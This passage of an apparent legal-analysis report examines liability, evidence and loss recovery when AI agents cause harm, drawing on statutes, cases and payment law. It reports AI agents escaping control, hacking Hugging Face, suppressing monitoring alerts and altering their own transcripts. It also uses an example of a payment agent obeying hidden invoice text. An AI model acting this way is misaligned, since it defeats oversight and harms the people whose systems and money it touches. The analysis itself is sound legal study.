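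Legal responsibility is harder to assign when an agent calls on other companies' agents. Srinivasan notes that the US rules on component parts assume somebody chose the parts in advance, but one AI agent may choose another during the task. Under the directive, a component is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to its integration, and merely making a connection technically possible doesn't count as consent. The maker of an agent that can use any service it finds online could argue that it never consented to the one that failed.

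### California's ban on one defence

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, found no case in which this defence had succeeded. It cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a bereavement fare, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

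The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet feared that courts would read the bill, AB 316, as barring any evidence about the AI, including evidence that someone else was at fault. The California Legislature's later analysis, *AB 316*, records that amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the point. The final law lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that another person shares the fault. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claim.

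AB 316 has the most effect when an agent errs by itself. If agent-0417 had mixed up two payees, the firm would be most tempted to blame the AI, but the law forbids that defense. AB 316 still allows other defenses. If an invoice misled the agent, the firm could argue, for example, that a criminal caused the loss or that the attack was unforeseeable. If a thief copied the key, the firm would argue that its agent did nothing.

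The right to point to other people's fault can save a defendant a lot of money. Suppose a client loses $48,000, and a jury in a negligence case assigns 60% of the fault to the fraudster, 30% to the firm and 10% to the client. California makes defendants jointly liable for financial losses, so the client could collect 90% from the firm, or $43,200. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the firm would owe $14,400.

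Srinivasan objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which company is barred from using the defence when several companies' agents are involved. The wording seems broad enough to stop every company from blaming its own AI, but each could still blame the others. She suggests that legislators choose a rule for such cases, such as joint liability, liability in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

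### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The AI Agent Accountability Act would make operators and developers liable when their agents hack into computer systems. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026, according to a release from Hawley's office carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the same day that they had introduced it, and Lopez still described it as a bill on 25 November. Its prospects are uncertain, since Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House.

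The sponsors want to change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. It is hard to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion because prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, who would not use the current law to bring a charge. The law professor Paul Ohm told senators that reports of the incident would read something like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks the law could still apply to repeat incidents, because only the first company this happened to could plausibly say it didn't know its agents might do this.

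Under the US bill described in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, an operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both operators and developers.

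These tests depend on fault, so a prosecutor who knew whose agent it was would still need evidence of what the company knew. If an outsider hijacked a small firm's agent and broke into a hospital's computers with it, the firm might well have known nothing. The bill wouldn't help the bookkeeping client either. The misled agent had permission to use the bank's payment interface, so its order wasn't hacking. If a thief breaks into the firm's machine instead, existing law already covers that.

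Two other federal proposals concern developers' liability more generally. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products. A supporter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* says it would let victims seek justice as they can with any other product. But *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a Reason article opposing the bill, quotes a fault standard, "failure to exercise reasonable care". In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers.

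### Strict liability or fault

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for certain kinds of harm however careful it was, while fault-based liability makes it pay only if its conduct fell below some standard.

One argument for holding operators strictly liable is that some losses remain even when everyone has been careful. In the earlier example, phone calls catch nine frauds in ten, which leaves an expected loss of about $920 a year. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm keeps the savings from using an agent while its clients bear this loss. Strict liability shifts the loss to the firm, which then has to include it in its prices and has a reason not to use the agent where the risk is too high. Clients also don't have to argue about precautions they couldn't observe.

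Gabison and Xian describe a similar argument, made by several legal scholars, for holding developers liable. AI systems are opaque, and users may be unable to find or fix a defect. The provider can usually prevent the accident more cheaply, so it should pay. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that a negligence claim usually requires the victim to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. If nobody knows how to make an advanced model reliable, there may be no such precaution, even though the developer chose to release the model. Weil would treat training and deploying some advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which people are liable even when they were careful. Weil is concerned with catastrophic risk, but the argument also applies to prompt injection,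 which developers have reduced but not eliminated.

The case for fault-based liability is that a defendant should pay only if it could reasonably have acted differently. A firm that phones suppliers, restricts payees and guards its key has taken the precautions that could reasonably be expected. Strict liability would make it the client's insurer against crime, and small firms may be poorly placed to bear that risk. Gabison and Xian also report a related complaint from developers, that they can't estimate their risk because they can't anticipate how customers will deploy their models. One customer may use a model to summarise newsletters while another uses the same model to move money. Contracts could divide the risk once the law has made clear who is liable by default, but a stranger harmed by an agent has no contract to rely on.

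Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), argue that the law should judge AI by objective standards, because a program has no intentions for a court to examine. They would require the people and companies that deploy AI to take reasonable care and reduce risks by a reasonable amount. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), doubts that conventional methods such as monitoring will be effective for agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret. If a firm can't supervise its agent properly, a court applying Ayres and Balkin's standard will struggle to decide what reasonable supervision would have been.

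A compromise is to treat the agent like an employee. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. Gabison and Xian suggest that negligence with potential vicarious liability may suit increasingly autonomous agents. The bookkeeping firm would then be liable whenever its agent performed worse than a competent clerk. A clerk couldn't have seen the hidden text but should have compared the new account number with the supplier list, as agent-0417 nearly always did in the replays without that text. This seems the best available rule for a payment agent because the client wouldn't need to investigate the firm's procedures, and the firm wouldn't pay for a fraud that would have fooled any competent clerk.

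The rules differ in how much the client must find out about why the money went astray.

| Rule | What the client must show | If a thief copied the key |
|---|---|---|
| The firm pays for whatever its agent's key signs | A valid signature | The firm pays |
| The firm pays for any harm its agent causes | That the agent, and not a thief, sent the order | The firm doesn't pay |
| The firm pays as it would for a careless employee | That the agent sent the order and a competent clerk wouldn't have | The firm doesn't pay |
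| The firm pays for its own negligence | Which failing let the fraud through | The firm pays if it guarded the key carelessly |
| The developer pays for defects in the agent | That a defect made the agent obey the hidden text | The developer doesn't pay, unless a defect exposed the key |

Only the first rule lets the client win by proving the agent's identity alone. It would be easy to apply, since nobody would need logs or replays. But it would make a firm pay for thefts it could not have prevented, and it would discourage operators from letting their agents sign anything they didn't have to.

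### The client's claims

The fraudster is liable for the full $48,000 in both versions, because tricking an agent into making a payment and ordering one with a stolen key both take someone else's money by deception. Johnson notes that criminals who have software act for them can face hacking charges themselves. The fraudster is hard for the client to find, because the registry doesn't list them. The best lead is the account that received the money.

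The client has a weak claim against the model vendor if the invoice misled the agent, mainly because the loss is purely financial. It might try the theory in *Mobley v. Workday*, a California case. FKKS describes how the court let discrimination claims proceed against a company whose AI tools screened job applicants, reasoning that the company could be liable as the employers' agent. But Workday had supplied a tool for a specific part of hiring, whereas a general model vendor only responds to requests from the firm's software. A company that sold a ready-made agent for paying invoices would be more like Workday.

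The firm itself might claim against the vendor under their contract. FKKS expects businesses to ask vendors to cover harm from unauthorised autonomous actions, and expects vendors to limit their liability and require human oversight. If the vendor's terms required a person to approve payments and the firm skipped this step, the firm would probably lose. If a thief made the payment with a copied key, neither the client nor the firm has a claim against the vendor for it, because the vendor's model was not involved.

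The bookkeeping firm is the client's best defendant. If the firm promised to pay the client's suppliers, it broke that promise by paying someone else, however careful it was. If it promised only reasonable skill and care, the client has to prove carelessness, much as it would in a negligence claim. The contract may also limit how much the firm owes.

The firm's liability could be stricter if it held the client's money in trust. In *Lloyds TSB v Markandan & Uddin* (2012), an English law firm released a lender's money to fraudsters posing as another firm's branch office. The Court of Appeal held that the law firm had breached its trust even though it had been deceived. English courts can excuse a trustee who acted honestly and reasonably, but the court refused because the firm had not been careful enough. A bookkeeping firm in the same position would need to show what its agent had checked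 before paying.

If a thief copied the key, the firm never ordered the payment, so the client would have to show that the firm had guarded the key badly or been slow to report the theft. The client would probably have no negligence claim against the firm if the firm kept the key in a secure chip, the thief exploited a flaw that nobody knew about, and the firm reported the theft as soon as it noticed. Unless the contract promised more, the client could then seek compensation only from the fraudster and, under payment law, from the bank.

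## Obtaining the records and proving the case

The client's best claim is against the bookkeeping firm, and the firm holds most of the evidence for it. The firm has the agent's log, the doctored invoice and the supplier list, and the model vendor has a record of what the model read. The client has little more than a bank statement. If the firm never phoned the supplier, it will be reluctant to provide evidence of that, and the vendor has no particular reason to help the client sue the firm, which is its customer.

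### From the first letter to the verdict

The client's lawyer would start by sending the firm a preservation letter, telling it to stop deleting anything connected with the payment. In US federal courts, a party must keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and the letter makes it hard for the firm to claim that it didn't expect one. (A $48,000 dispute would normally go to a state court, but many states have modelled their rules on the federal ones.) A firm that receives only a general request may save its emails and let other records expire, so the letter should name the records that disappear easily, such as the original invoice file, the text the model received, past versions of the supplier list, and the security logs of the machine that held the key.

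When the firm loses electronic records anyway, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the firm only if the firm meant to deprive the client of them. If the firm carelessly let an automatic deletion run, the judge can only do what is needed to cure the harm to the client's case, such as by letting the client present evidence about the loss. A firm can therefore be better off if it carelessly loses a log that would have proved its fault.

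The vendor isn't a party to the case, so it generally has no duty to keep anything for the client until it receives a subpoena or court order. Courts sometimes override a vendor's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. But OpenAI was the defendant, and a judge would hesitate to impose such a broad order on an outside company over one payment.

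Once the client has sued, it can demand documents from the firm and subpoena the vendor. The firm may object that the log contains other clients' invoices, and the vendor may object that its safeguards are trade secrets. Judges usually respond by narrowing the request or by letting only lawyers and experts see the material. A request for the log of the run in which agent-0417 opened the invoice is narrow. The client would also like to see logs of earlier runs in which the agent paid a changed account without checking, because they could show that the firm had been warned. The firm will resist this second request much harder.

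The client must then authenticate the records by showing that they are what the client claims they are. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the records genuine. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produced a record, or that a copy's hash matches the original. A signed, hash-chained log fits these rules well. However, authentication establishes only that the system produced the log, and the jury must still decide whether the entries are true.

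To prove what caused the payment, the client needs an expert. Rule 34 allows a party to test and sample electronic records, not just read them, so the client could ask for a copy of the agent's saved state and rerun the payment. Under Rule 702, the client must show that, more likely than not, the expert used a reliable method and applied it reliably. Replays meet this standard fairly well because they come with error margins and the firm's own expert can repeat them. If the vendor has retired the model, though, neither expert can run the test properly. Sixty hours of an expert's time at $400 an hour (invented figures) would cost $24,000, half the amount in dispute. At that price, many clients would settle or argue a point that is cheaper to prove, such as that the firm never phoned.

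In a civil case, the client must prove that each part of its claim is more likely true than not. Assuming that the agent rather than a thief sent the order, the invented replays gave a 97% chance that the hidden text was necessary, or 82% on the most cautious figures. If the other records make that assumption 90% likely, the chance that hidden text caused the payment is 0.90 × 0.97, or about 87%, and about 74% on the cautious figures. Either figure would be enough to prove this point in a civil case, though a criminal conviction should require much stronger proof. The client would still have to prove that the firm was careless, unless the contract made the firm liable regardless.

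### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI had announced that the agents involved were its own, so nobody had to trace them. The dispute is about what OpenAI knew, what it told the public, and which records it has handed over.

MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI in August to preserve everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion, including its use of other accounts and services. When Alabama later opened an investigation, OpenAI said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

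Alabama also sent a subpoena, which defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" as any incident that month in which OpenAI's models or agents got into a device, network, account or database without authorisation (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). With a narrower definition, OpenAI could have answered only about Hugging Face. California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

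The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants not yet identified. It brings claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous, deliberately removed safeguards from them for testing, and ran them in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had strict control. The state also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

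It is unclear even when OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to California, OpenAI claims it learned this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Yet OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert on 19 July, the day before the two companies compared credentials. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff hadn't yet understood the alert. OpenAI has the staff's messages from that day, which would probably settle the question.

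Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) sets out what the state wants:

- court orders making OpenAI stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance;
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant;
- restitution of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly;
- the surrender of any profits from the violations.

The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 at $2,500 per violation, a very small sum for OpenAI. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case where the violations were deceptive marketing communications. Counting OpenAI's public statements the same way could produce a far larger total. California therefore needs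 detailed records to prove the amount of the penalties as well as the violations.

California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". According to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the state's conclusion that nobody outside the company knows the true extent of the violations.

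OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July, publishing a technical report and an independent report, strengthening its safeguards, and creating a framework for identifying misbehaving agents. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would keep doing so. None of this accounts for the difference between 80 and 27. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, most of the undisclosed incidents may never have affected anyone outside OpenAI, but an outsider can't check that without the incident files.

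California still has to prove its allegations. Unlike the bookkeeping client, a state attorney general can issue subpoenas before suing and ask a court to enforce them. Now that California has sued, it can also use ordinary discovery. Even full disclosure might leave gaps because, according to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents in the July incident had also found ways to alter their own transcripts. California would be wise to compare OpenAI's logs with those of Hugging Face and the other companies whose services the agents used.

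### European disclosure orders and presumptions

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is tougher on defendants that withhold evidence. It won't help the bookkeeping client, whose loss is purely financial, but it could help the homeowner whose pipes burst after a household agent obeyed an email and turned off the heating.

Under Article 9, the homeowner must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Photographs of the damage and a notification that the agent had switched off the heating might be enough. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. The court can also require this evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which matters when it consists of thousands of lines of agent log. The manufacturer can get a similar order against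 the homeowner, for example to disclose the original email.

The homeowner normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Article 10 makes this easier in five situations.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
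| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the homeowner shows that a defect, causation or both are likely | Whichever of these the homeowner showed to be likely |

The last row is the most useful for AI because Recital 48 gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of something a claimant shouldn't have to explain. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a log showing that a burglar had turned off the heating with a stolen password, but would have more trouble if it had kept no such log.

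Unlike the American rule on lost records, the presumption for failing to disclose evidence doesn't require intent to hide it. But Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the manufacturer had already deleted the log on its normal schedule, it could argue that it had nothing to disclose and that the presumption therefore doesn't apply. Courts will have to decide whether to accept that argument.

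The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have created disclosure orders for negligence claims too, but withdrew it in 2025. The orders would have covered only high-risk AI systems, which probably wouldn't have included an agent that pays invoices.

### How long companies must keep their logs

The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep logs. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor how the system is working. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change these periods.

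None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. It postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices. Paying a company's invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the bookkeeping firm could delete its agent's log after a week without breaking these articles.

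Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue. The Product Liability Directive generally gives an injured person three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A deployer that kept the log for only six months could delete it in month seven, and the manufacturer could face a claim over the same event in month thirty. Article 12 also doesn't expressly require the log to be tamper-evident or to include everything the model read. A company could probably comply with a log that recorded the time and amount of each payment but not the hidden text that led the agent to make one of them.

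### The Horizon scandal

More records don't always lead to better justice. From 1999, the British Post Office ran its branch accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters owned the branches, and they and their staff logged in under individual user IDs, so Horizon linked every transaction to a named account. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of those cases.

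In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. In the older version of the system, a transaction that Fujitsu's staff inserted at a branch counter could appear under the ID of whoever was logged on there. The Post Office had denied for years that such remote access was possible. Fujitsu's records couldn't rule it out in a particular case, because until 2015 they showed little more than when staff with special access had logged on and off.

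Horizon had something like a tamper-evident log. Fujitsu's standard witness statements described numbered messages, and checksums that would reveal any change to the archived data. These protected a transaction only once it was in the archive, so a false transaction created by a bug would have received a number and checksum like any other.

Signing the accounts could make a subpostmaster's position worse. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, for a shortfall of about £26,000. Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, so the judge held in 2007 that he had to prove they were wrong. He represented himself, couldn't examine the system, and lost. The court also ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him. An operator whose agent signs every entry in a faulty log could likewise have to disprove a record it had no means to check.

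The law made such cases harder to defend. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in a 1999 Act, on the Law Commission's advice. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The subpostmasters couldn't produce that evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu had it. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating each shortfall as a real loss that the accused had to explain. Acts of the UK and Scottish parliaments quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

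Reform of the presumption itself has been much slower. In January 2025, more than five years after the *Bates* judgment, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing it, but the law had not changed by the end of that year. The ministry suggested treating software-generated evidence differently from evidence that a device merely captures, such as text messages and breathalyser readings. An agent's log would probably count as software-generated.

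A presumption of reliability is dangerous even for a system that is nearly always right. In an invented example, 10,000 branches have 20 real thefts a year, and the software is right about 99.5% of the honest branches. It would still report about 50 false shortfalls alongside the 20 thefts, so around seven in ten accusations would be wrong.

### Contesting a signed log

Suppose the bookkeeping firm runs its agent on a cloud platform that keeps and signs the log. The log shows agent-0417 ordering the $48,000 payment, and the firm believes that a thief did it. Before the log counts against the firm, the firm should be able to contest:

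- who could use the signing key or insert entries, including the platform's own staff, and what they did with that access;
- which faults the platform already knew about, and whether any of them could have produced this entry;
- whether the log is complete, which means seeing all of it for the relevant period and not an extract chosen by the other side;
- whether the entry agrees with records the platform doesn't control, such as the bank's and the model vendor's;
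- whether the other side's replays used the right model and settings, which the firm's own expert should be able to test.

The usual objection is that courts accept computer records every day, and simple cases would take months if every defendant could demand a full technical examination. This concern was part of the reason for repealing the old English rule. Paul Marshall and colleagues offer a reasonable compromise in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). The party relying on the records would first disclose documents that a well-run organisation should already have, such as its list of known errors, its security audits and its access controls. It would have to prove that the system was reliable only if those documents, or the lack of them, gave grounds for doubt.

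The defendant should get documents before having to identify a specific fault, because the reverse order would have failed the subpostmasters. If the platform refuses to disclose its error list and access records, the court should give the platform's log no weight against the firm unless outside records support it.

A log needs less testing when the other side uses it against the firm that kept it. If the firm's own log shows no phone call to the supplier, the client can reasonably rely on it as evidence that the firm made no call. An entry that clears the firm still needs independent evidence to support it.

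## Recovering the loss and stopping further harm

A client that can prove its case still needs to find someone who can pay. The fraudster has probably moved the $48,000, and the bookkeeping firm may not have that much, so the client will usually ask its bank first. Payment law already has fairly detailed rules on who bears the loss when a fraudster tricks a bank customer into sending money. Who bears it mostly depends on whether the customer authorised the payment and what the bank checked.

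### American rules for a business account

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted, covers most bank transfers by businesses. Arizona Legislature's *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders* contains the main section, under which an order binds the customer if the customer authorised it or agency law attributes it to them. An unauthorised order can also bind the customer, as a "verified" order, if the customer and the bank had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure. For the order to bind the customer, the bank must also prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written instruction from the customer restricting which orders to accept.

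When the invoice misleads agent-0417, the client bears the $48,000 loss. The bank can probably win on the agent's apparent authority alone. If a court disagreed, the bank could still rely on having checked the signature and certificate as agreed.

When a thief uses a copied key, nobody authorised the order, so the bank has to rely on verification. Under section 4A-203, the client can then avoid the loss only by proving that the thief was not someone it had trusted with payment duties, had not got into the client's transmitting equipment, and had not obtained the key from a source the client controlled. It doesn't matter whether the client was at fault. Here the thief copied the key from the bookkeeping firm's machine. The client could argue that it didn't control that machine, but the firm used it to send the client's orders, so the argument may well fail. The client would have a much better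 case if the thief had obtained the key by breaking into the bank. If the client proved its case, section 4A-204 would require the bank to refund the money with interest, though a client that took more than 90 days to report the fraud could lose the interest.

Courts sometimes find a bank's procedure commercially unreasonable, as a federal appeals court did in *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012). Thieves had used stolen login details to take about $589,000 from a construction company, of which the bank blocked or recovered about $243,000. The bank's software had flagged the transfers as high-risk, but nobody acted on the warnings. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), another appeals court left a $440,000 loss with a company that had turned down the bank's offer to require two people to approve each transfer. A client that refused payee approval because it would slow down the agent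 could expect similar treatment.

Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *336.4A-202 Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* has newer wording, from a 2022 revision of the model law, that requires the bank to prove only that it met its own obligations under the procedure. If the procedure also required the customer to keep the key in a secure chip and the customer didn't, the bank could still rely on the checks it ran.

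The client's best protection is a written instruction to pay only accounts on an approved list. A bank that accepted the instruction and then paid the fraudster could not claim to have followed the client's restrictions or to have reasonably believed the agent had authority. It would probably have to refund the $48,000 in both versions of the case.

The victim is less likely to recover the money from the bank that received it. If the order named the real supplier but gave the fraudster's account number, the receiving bank could rely on the number unless it actually knew that the name and number didn't match. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a manufacturer sent about $559,000 to a fraudster who had changed a steel supplier's bank details. A federal appeals court overturned a judgment against the receiving credit union because the credit union didn't actually know about the mismatch.

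*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens have told customers that customers are liable for what agents do with their accounts. *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining such policies. These terms can't remove a bank's duty under Article 4A to refund an unauthorised and unverified order, or consumers' equivalent rights under federal law. They matter more when an agent has been misled, because the customer did give that agent access.

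### Philipp v Barclays

English law starts from a similar position. In 2018, fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000 from her Barclays account to the United Arab Emirates. She gave the instructions herself, believing she was protecting the money. She argued that the bank should have recognised the signs of fraud and delayed the payments.

The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in July 2023, reasoning that a bank has a strict duty to carry out payments its customer has authorised (DLA Piper, *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court*, 2023). The *Quincecare* duty, named after a 1992 case, concerns instructions from a customer's agent, such as a company director who is stealing from the company. If the bank has reasonable grounds to believe the agent is defrauding the customer, it shouldn't pay without checking (Linklaters, *The Supreme Court refuses to extend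 Quincecare duty of care*). Philipp had relied on this duty but had no agent for the bank to suspect.

The firm is the bookkeeping client's legal agent, so *Philipp* doesn't automatically defeat the client's claim. If the firm dishonestly sent the client's money to an accomplice, this would be a fairly standard case for the *Quincecare* duty. But an honest firm whose program was misled isn't defrauding anyone, so the client would have to argue that the bank had good reason to think the payment fell outside the firm's authority. A single payment to a new account, within the limit, is weak evidence of that.

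Travers Smith reports that the court did let one part of Philipp's claim continue, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the payments once the fraud came to light. A client whose agent was misled could make the same argument, but it would need to show that a faster attempt would have recovered some of the money.

### The UK reimbursement scheme

The Supreme Court left the question of compensating deceived payers to regulators and Parliament. A compulsory reimbursement scheme took effect in October 2024 for authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster deceives someone into sending a bank transfer. It covers individuals, charities with an annual income under £1 million, and microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and a bank may deduct an excess of up to £100. The sending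 and receiving banks split the cost equally. Banks can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which sets the scheme's rules, reported in its July update that in the 18 months to the end of March 2026, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money in reimbursable claims (PSR, 2026). Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected only 3% because the customer had not taken enough care. An independent review, described in Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), found that the policies had reduced fraud losses and produced a net benefit in their first year.

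The 88% covers only claims that fell within the scheme. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were reimbursable, so nearly a third were excluded. The average refund was around £1,050, which makes a loss the size of the bookkeeping client's very unusual. If banks decided that agent payments didn't qualify, those claims would also be excluded, and the 88% would stay the same.

### Can a fraudster deceive a customer through software?

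A British microbusiness that loses £48,000 in the same way gets back at least £47,900 if the scheme applies, and the two banks pay about £23,950 each. But the rules define the fraud as manipulating, deceiving or persuading "a consumer" into making the transfer, and RUSI points out that they don't explain how this definition applies when the fraudster manipulates software.

The bank's argument is that the fraudster deceived a program and no customer believed anything false. The business could reply that a company can only be deceived through whoever handles its affairs. If a fraudster fooled its human bookkeeper, few people would deny that the company had been deceived, and the company used the agent for the same work. This reply seems stronger for a company than for an individual. It also fits the scheme's purpose of protecting people from fraudsters they could not reasonably have spotted.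 Still, a bank that refused to reimburse the business could rely on the ordinary meaning of "deceive" until a regulator, an ombudsman or a court decided otherwise.

The business could also claim that the payment was unauthorised. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must promptly refund a payment that the customer didn't consent to. A customer can consent in advance, so the bank would say that the business consented when it set up the agent. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified account details from a wider power to choose recipients. A business that gave only the narrower permission could say that it never consented to this payment. A detailed delegation record would be good evidence, but the bank needs to see it. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers an industry conference where panellists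 discussed the problem that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised.

The business would be worst off if it lost both arguments, with the bank treating the payment as authorised but saying that no customer was deceived. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* expects regulators will need to extend the reimbursement scheme to cover manipulated agents. It also suggests splitting authorisation into two stages, one for the power given to the agent and one for whether each payment stayed within it. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) asked in July whether the rules on consent and on liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow found no government response as of 16 November.

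Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) proposes allocating the loss according to the quality of the permissions and safeguards and how each party behaved. Customers will have little reason to trust agents if they bear every loss within an agent's technical limits, but making providers bear every unexpected result may make useful automation cost too much to offer.

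### Consumer accounts, cards and stablecoins

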